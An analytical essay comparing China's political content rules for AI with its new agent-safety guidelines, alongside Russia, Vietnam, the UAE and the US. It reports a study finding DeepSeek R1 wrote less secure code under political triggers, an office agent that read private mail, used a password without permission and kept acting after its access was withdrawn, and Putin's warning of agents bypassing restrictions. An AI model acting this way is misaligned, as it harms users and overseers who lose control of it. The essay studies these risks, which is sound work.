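The most alarming claim about side effects comes from *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), published by the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike. Its researchers gave DeepSeek's R1 model 50 programming tasks and varied one detail in the instructions, such as who the code was for. They ran every task five times with each of 121 versions of this detail, making 30,250 prompts per model. Another AI model judged whether the code was secure, and it agreed with a human reviewer on 91 per cent of a sample of 85 answers.

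R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19 per cent of its answers when the prompt had no added detail, and in 27.2 per cent when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. It refused 45 per cent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, sometimes after writing a detailed plan for the code in its reasoning.

The Tibet result is weaker than it looks. Each version of the instructions produced 250 answers. If the 19 per cent baseline also rests on 250 answers, and each answer is independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about three times in 100. But with 120 versions to compare with the baseline, one would expect three or four such differences by chance alone. CrowdStrike says that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet led to significantly less secure code, but doesn't give the rates behind this claim. In *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok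 Both Toe the Party Line*, Uren (2025) suspected that CrowdStrike had picked out its worst results.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write bad code for these groups. It suggests that R1 may have learned to associate "Uyghurs" with something bad and then behaved badly when the word appeared. This would be a case of "emergent misalignment", in which training on a narrow subject has unintended effects elsewhere. *Conditional misalignment* makes this somewhat more plausible by showing that a few words of context can bring out bad behaviour, although the models it studied were trained on flawed code rather than censored history.

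CrowdStrike also found the same bias, often stronger, in a smaller model trained on R1's answers. When Naseh and colleagues tested that model, it censored only 0.15 per cent of their prompts. If political training had caused the flaws, one might expect a model that hardly censors to have fewer of them. The smaller model could have learned the associations without the refusals, but nobody has shown this.

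No independent replication seems to have appeared. A good one would train two copies of the same model, include political refusals in the training of only one, and compare the security of the code they write. It would also have to be run by someone who doesn't sell security software. CrowdStrike's selective figures make it harder to dismiss a complaint by Wang Lihong, the CAC official who warned about models attacking real systems. According to Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack*, Wang said that some countries use misleading test reports to discredit other countries' AI models.

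### What is new in China's rules for agents?

In the same remarks, on 1 September 2026, Wang said that as AI moves from answering questions to performing tasks, the risks shift from harmful content to autonomous actions. Her warning about agents such as OpenClaw concerned a more conventional risk, that attackers could exploit the agents' extensive access to a user's computer and turn them into "covert accomplices".

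The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had begun to act on this in May with its guidelines on agents. In its *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official named three risks of agents: privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and behavioural loss of control. All three occurred with the office agent, which read private mail, used a password without permission and kept receiving receipts after the administrator had withdrawn its access.

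The guidelines also ask for tools that detect anomalies in an agent's behaviour, in the translation edited by the newsletter Sinocism. For the office agent, their four steps against "non-compliant" behaviour would mean:

- **Detect:** software notices that an expenses agent has logged in to a director's mailbox.
- **Intervene:** an administrator pauses the task and asks why.
- **Block:** the mail server rejects the agent's next request.
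- **Recover:** staff delete the forwarding rule and change the password.

Part of this resembles the duty to stop and correct illegal answers under the chatbot rules. Recovery changes more, because a company can delete a bad answer, even if people have already read it, but may have to repair several other systems after an agent takes a bad action.

The user's role also differs. The chatbot rules make the company police its users, while the agent guidelines make users supervisors with the final say. Their supervision would have helped in Hangzhou only if the software had forced the agent to ask before opening the mailbox. Even then, an employee who has approved 40 harmless requests that morning may approve the next one without reading it.

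Other parts of the guidelines come from the older system. "Non-compliant" could describe a forbidden political post as well as an unauthorised log-in, so a developer might add another political classifier and claim to have improved its detection. The guidelines also support mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, the media and public security. A bad action in a hospital or a car can injure someone, but the inclusion of the media suggests that officials still care about what agents publish.

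The CAC official put "ideological guidance" first among the drafting priorities. The official explained that this means Xi's thought guides the policy, which is a standard opening for Chinese policy documents, so readers can infer little about agents from the order.

The guidelines are meant to spread agents as well as control them. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports that they list 19 typical uses, from scientific research to social governance. They also support a national plan for agents and similar products to reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027. The passage on detecting and blocking bad behaviour is in a section on developing the industry's technology. It calls for developers to improve their abilities but sets no level they must reach.

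Version 3.0 of the Framework gives agents more space, including a nine-page appendix on managing their risks, the longest of its three appendices. In the main text, TC260 sorts these risks into four groups: misuse of identity and permissions, faulty planning, compromised tools, and corrupted or stolen memory. None of these is about forbidden content. The office agent's log-in would belong in the first group, and its decision to look for a password in the second.

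In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, gave much the same reason as Wang for the new emphasis, which is that models now perform tasks. Wen added that regulators may use the Framework as a benchmark.

The mandatory standard on agent safety would have more force than either document or the filing standard for chatbots, which is only recommended. Brian Tse of Concordia AI expects it to be the first of its kind in the world, The Standard reported. Its drafters have some earlier work to build on. The China Software Industry Association's *Security requirements for action of artificial intelligence agent* (2025) is a standard devoted to what agents do. *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a proposal by employees of the telecoms company China Mobile, sets out 55 measures and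 combines static tests, dynamic tests and simulated attacks.

The choice of test will matter more than the number of measures. If the drafters copied the question bank, an assessor could ask the office agent a thousand times whether it would use a colleague's password without permission, and it would probably answer no every time. The assessor would learn more by giving it the expenses to add up, leaving a password where it can find it, withdrawing the agent's access halfway through, and checking what is still running.

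## Do other governments show the same link?

Russia also makes political demands on AI models, and its president now warns about agents that evade their restrictions. But he mostly treats the two as separate problems, much as Chinese officials do. The United States also has a content rule and some official interest in keeping AI under control, so a government doesn't have to be authoritarian to have both. There is too little evidence on Vietnam and the Gulf monarchies to tell whether they show the same link.

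### Why one country isn't enough

China is an authoritarian state whose leaders talk about uncontrolled AI. It also trails the United States in AI, can't freely buy the best chips, relies on technology for growth and gives scientists unusual access to its leaders. Any of these five conditions could explain what Chinese officials say about AI, and we can't tell which ones do from China alone because all five are present there.

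No country matches China in everything except its political system, so there is no ideal comparison. One can still check whether other authoritarian governments hold similar views and whether a democracy with content rules holds different ones. If authoritarian rule were enough to make leaders fear uncontrolled AI, the leaders of most autocracies should show that fear.

Governments also borrow from each other, which makes agreement between them less informative. Since 2023, China has been asking other countries to endorse its principles on human control. An official in Moscow or Hanoi who uses that phrase might have worked out the danger independently or might be repeating a friendly government's language.

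### Russia's values test

Russia's parliament passed an AI law in July 2026, completing all three readings in two days, according to CNews' *Как в России будут регулировать искусственный интеллект* (2026). Interfax reported in *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) that Vladimir Putin signed it later that month. The law covers models with at least one billion parameters, a threshold low enough to include some models that can run on a phone.

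One of its principles calls for the use of AI to rest on "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values", which include patriotism, service to the Fatherland, strong families and historical memory, as well as human dignity and rights. This resembles the demand in Article 4 of China's Interim Measures that companies uphold the core socialist values. Another principle is to prevent threats to the constitutional order and state security.

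Russia requires a political test only for models that developers want the state to recognise as "sovereign" or "national", whereas China requires one for every public chatbot. A Russian company must control a sovereign model at every stage of development, while a national model may use foreign components with open licences. Developers of recognised models can get state support and access to data from government systems.

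Vedomosti's *Испытательные лаборатории проверят духовность и нравственность ИИ* (2026) describes the procedure then under discussion. The developer would give a testing laboratory documents on the model's design and filters. The laboratory would ask the model benchmark questions and try to get around its restrictions with hidden instructions, then report to a government commission on whether the answers fit traditional values. The FSB, Russia's domestic security service, was to help prepare the rules. The independent channel TV Rain reported in *Минцифры разработало правила проверки ИИ-моделей* (2026) that it had found the digital ministry's draft on the government's website on 30 November.

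An assessor following this procedure would judge answers, as in China. The attempts to get around the restrictions might reveal weaknesses that also matter for agents, but the procedure, as Vedomosti describes it, does not test whether a system stops when its operator tells it to.

The bill originally had a third category, "trusted" models. Only these models, which would have needed a security certificate, could have run in government information systems and critical infrastructure. According to Kommersant's *Госдума в первом чтении одобрила проект о регулировании ИИ* (2026), businesses complained that this would raise costs and delay products, and the drafters removed the category but kept the values check.

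That looks a little like crowding out, since the political requirement stayed and a security requirement was dropped. But the pressure to drop it came from companies worried about money, not from censors who needed the staff. The certificate was also a general security measure and might not have covered loss of control. Kommersant attributes the lighter approach to Russia's fear of falling further behind in a world market where its share is about 2 per cent. Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the adopted text as mainly an incentive for developers.

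### Putin on values and on agents

Putin discussed both subjects on 26 November 2026, at a Moscow conference organised by the state-controlled bank Sber. He wanted Russia to define which steps an AI agent may not take without human oversight. TASS's *AI boundaries without human oversight must be clearly defined* reports him as saying that agents were becoming "increasingly intelligent and cunning" and were bypassing some restrictions or trying to. The Russian newspaper *Vzglyad* (2026) quotes him as saying that agents don't ask permission for each step and can act outside human attention and control.

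This is clearly about loss of control, although Putin seemed at least as interested in the commercial possibilities. He described an "agent economy" in which agents acting for people and companies sign contracts and pay each other, and he proposed ways for AI to make deals.

In his remarks on values, he described a different danger, saying that a model trained on foreign values imperceptibly passes them on to millions of users. He called the collection of Russian training data a matter of "the sovereignty of our thinking", according to TASS's *IN BRIEF*. A year earlier, he had said that language models could influence the views of entire nations, as Bryanski (2025) reported in *Russia's Putin calls for national AI task force*.

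Putin came closest to joining the two concerns when he said that Russia must set its own requirements for the "safety, quality and behavior" of its models, in the translation in Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026). A model's "behavior" could mean its opinions or its actions. Vedomosti's *Что заявил Путин о стратегии развития ИИ* (2026) quotes a version in which the purpose is to keep foreign values from influencing society. If that version is accurate, Putin used "safety" partly in a political sense, as Chinese officials often use *anquan*. But Sputnik's translation doesn't include the clause about values, so Vedomosti may have combined two of his points.

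Neither version includes the argument that carry-over requires. Putin didn't say that a disobedient agent could bring down his government. His warning that somebody might press a "button" and stop everything working was about dependence on foreign technology, the industrial sense of "controllable".

There is also some evidence from Russia. *Βλαντίμιρ Πούτιν* (2026), an article on the Greek site Newsbomb, relays a Financial Times report that Russian security services took parts of Putin's protective surveillance system off the internet after the United States and Israel killed Iran's supreme leader in February 2026. Israeli intelligence had spent years inside Tehran's camera network, and AI had helped to find patterns in the footage.

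If the report is right, fear for a ruler's safety changed how his guards use technology, and a change in practice is better evidence than a speech. But the guards were protecting him from foreign spies equipped with AI, the kind of danger that dominates Chen Yixin's list in China. The episode doesn't seem to have made the Russian state wary of AI itself, since it plans to increase its AI-equipped cameras from 1.2 million to 5 million by 2030.

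### Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates

Vietnam could be the most useful comparison. A communist party rules it, but it has no companies near the frontier of AI and no comparable rivalry with the United States. If Vietnamese leaders feared that an escaped AI could threaten the party, Chinese conditions such as the race with America would seem less important in explaining that fear.

Vietnam's National Assembly passed an AI law in December 2025. The law bans using AI to make or spread fake content that could seriously harm national security or public order. It also includes the principle that people should keep control of AI systems and be able to intervene. This principle is weak evidence that Vietnam's leaders fear uncontrolled AI, since the European Union also requires human oversight of high-risk AI. It is unclear whether they link uncontrolled AI to the Communist Party's survival.

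Even less is clear about the United Arab Emirates, a Gulf monarchy that has invested heavily in AI. Its 2021 cybercrime law punishes the spread of rumours online, whether a person or a chatbot wrote them. In 2023 the country also signed the Bletchley Declaration, which mentions unintended problems of control. Both texts are too old to show how the country's rulers regarded more capable AI agents in 2025 and 2026.

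"Gap" in the table means that evidence is missing, not that the government has said nothing.

| Government | Demands on AI content | Loss of control | Does it tie the two together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Political tests for public chatbots | Leaders' warnings, the Framework, agent guidelines | Shared vocabulary, but mostly separate measures |
| Russia | Values check for models seeking special status | Putin's call for limits on agents | Perhaps in one phrase about "behaviour" |
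| Vietnam | Ban on fakes that threaten security or public order | Legal principle of human control | Gap |
| United Arab Emirates | General law on online rumours | Bletchley signature in 2023; gap for 2025–2026 | Gap |
| United States | Neutrality rule for models that federal agencies buy | Support for research on control; mixed statements by leaders | Not in the 2025 order |

### The American order on "woke AI"

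On 23 July 2025 Donald Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its main example of an ideology that distorts answers, and cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures. If a company breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge the company for the cost of removing the model.

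The order doesn't govern what a company offers to the public. An American chatbot can criticise the president and stay on sale, whereas a Chinese company whose chatbot criticised Xi would be in serious trouble. On paper, Russia's values check is closer to the American order than to China's filing procedure, because both offer state support or business as a reward. But Russian developers who don't want special status still have to worry about other laws against political speech, including one that makes it a crime to "discredit" the army.

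Trump's administration published a national AI plan on the same day as the order. The plan called for the government's standards agency to remove references to misinformation and diversity from its guidance on AI risk. Another section called for research on how to understand and control advanced models, partly because the armed forces can't safely rely on unpredictable systems. The plan also called for evaluations of whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's views. American officials thus addressed political bias and technical control separately, so the similar separation in China's Framework may not be particular to China.

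The administration's public statements were less consistent. In February 2025 Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety, and promised to keep American AI free of ideological bias. He attributed his focus on opportunities to a worry that too much caution would hold the industry back, not to his concern about bias. By November 2026 the treasury secretary was describing an agreement on human control of military AI, while Trump still called the technology almost completely good.

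The American case shows that very different kinds of government want some influence over how AI answers political questions. It doesn't show that the two forms of control are equivalent, because American companies can rely on courts, elections and private customers.

### China compared with itself

Since the government published its national AI plan in 2017, official language on loss of control has gone from very little to leaders' warnings and detailed guidelines on agents. ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) describes the latest stage as turning general principles into concrete rules. Party rule alone can't explain this change, because the Party has been in power the whole time and the concern should otherwise have been visible much earlier.

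The regime did become more personal after 2017, as Xi removed the limit on presidential terms in 2018 and has concentrated power since. But official interest surged in 2023, five years after the term limit was removed and only months after ChatGPT came out.

A better objection is that Party rule might matter only in combination with capable AI. Leaders who fear rivals may not worry about AI until it becomes capable, and then worry more than elected leaders would. This version of carry-over is harder to test. If it is right, autocracies should have reacted more strongly than democracies to the same advances. But Britain organised the first international summit on the dangers of advanced AI in 2023, three years before Putin's warning about cunning agents.

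Changes in the technology are a simpler explanation for the increase in warnings. Putin was in power in both 2025 and 2026, but by his second speech agents had become common, and he was talking about a "black October" of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Chinese regulators said they were paying more attention to AI's actions because it had moved from answering questions to performing tasks. Two governments could respond to the same news without having the same fear. The timing therefore doesn't rule out a further effect of authoritarian rule, but the increase can be explained without one.

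### Rival explanations

Three other explanations could account for how China treats the risk:

- Chinese developers may be too far behind the most advanced models to have met the dangers that American companies report.
- Chinese officials may suspect that American warnings are meant to preserve America's lead.
- Leaders who need AI for economic growth may not want to act on a danger if the remedy is to slow down.

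Eric Xu of Huawei gave the first explanation at a press conference in Shanghai on 17 September 2026. He said American developers have "massive computing power" and might perceive a type of risk that Chinese developers cannot. He therefore suggested that Chinese companies speed up, although The Standard's *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet* also quotes him calling for a balance between development and risk management.

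Xu has an interest in this advice, because Huawei is the main domestic supplier of the equipment Chinese companies would need to speed up. But Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab agrees with Xu's premise (Stan 2026, *'Speed up their pace'*). Qian also thinks people at American laboratories may see more dangerous things because progress there is faster.

Xu's conclusion is harder to defend than his premise. A company that waits to feel a risk before preparing for it may be unable to stop the first serious incident. Chinese developers have also begun to see warning signs at their present level. In a DeepSeek paper mentioned in the Korea Times, the company's founder and his co-authors call agents' behaviour potentially "untrustworthy".

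Distance from the frontier explains the attitude of Chinese companies better than the attitude of Chinese leaders, who warn about loss of control more than the companies do. It also fits Russia poorly, since Russia is further behind than China, yet Putin described AI agents that evade their restrictions.

Some Chinese researchers share the state media's suspicion of American motives, according to VTC News' *Huawei*, a Vietnamese report based on Reuters. That suspicion is a reason to reject a pause, but not to leave Chinese agents untested. Someone who distrusts American companies might want more safeguards against those companies' models.

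The priority governments give to growth fits the widest range of evidence. Russian businesses got a security requirement removed, Putin warned against excessive bans, and Vance put opportunity ahead of safety. China also wants safeguards without slowing AI development. Because all three governments share this priority, it can't explain why China's warnings are more detailed than Russia's, but it helps explain why none of them has adopted a policy of slowing down.

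These explanations also lead to different predictions about what happens if Chinese models catch up. If distance is the main reason for limited concern, Chinese companies should start publishing more tests of loss of control once their own models misbehave more seriously. If suspicion is the main reason, the companies should worry more about their own incidents but still dismiss American incidents. If growth matters most, officials should ask for more safeguards when the economy is strong and give way to companies when it is weak, regardless of how the models behave.
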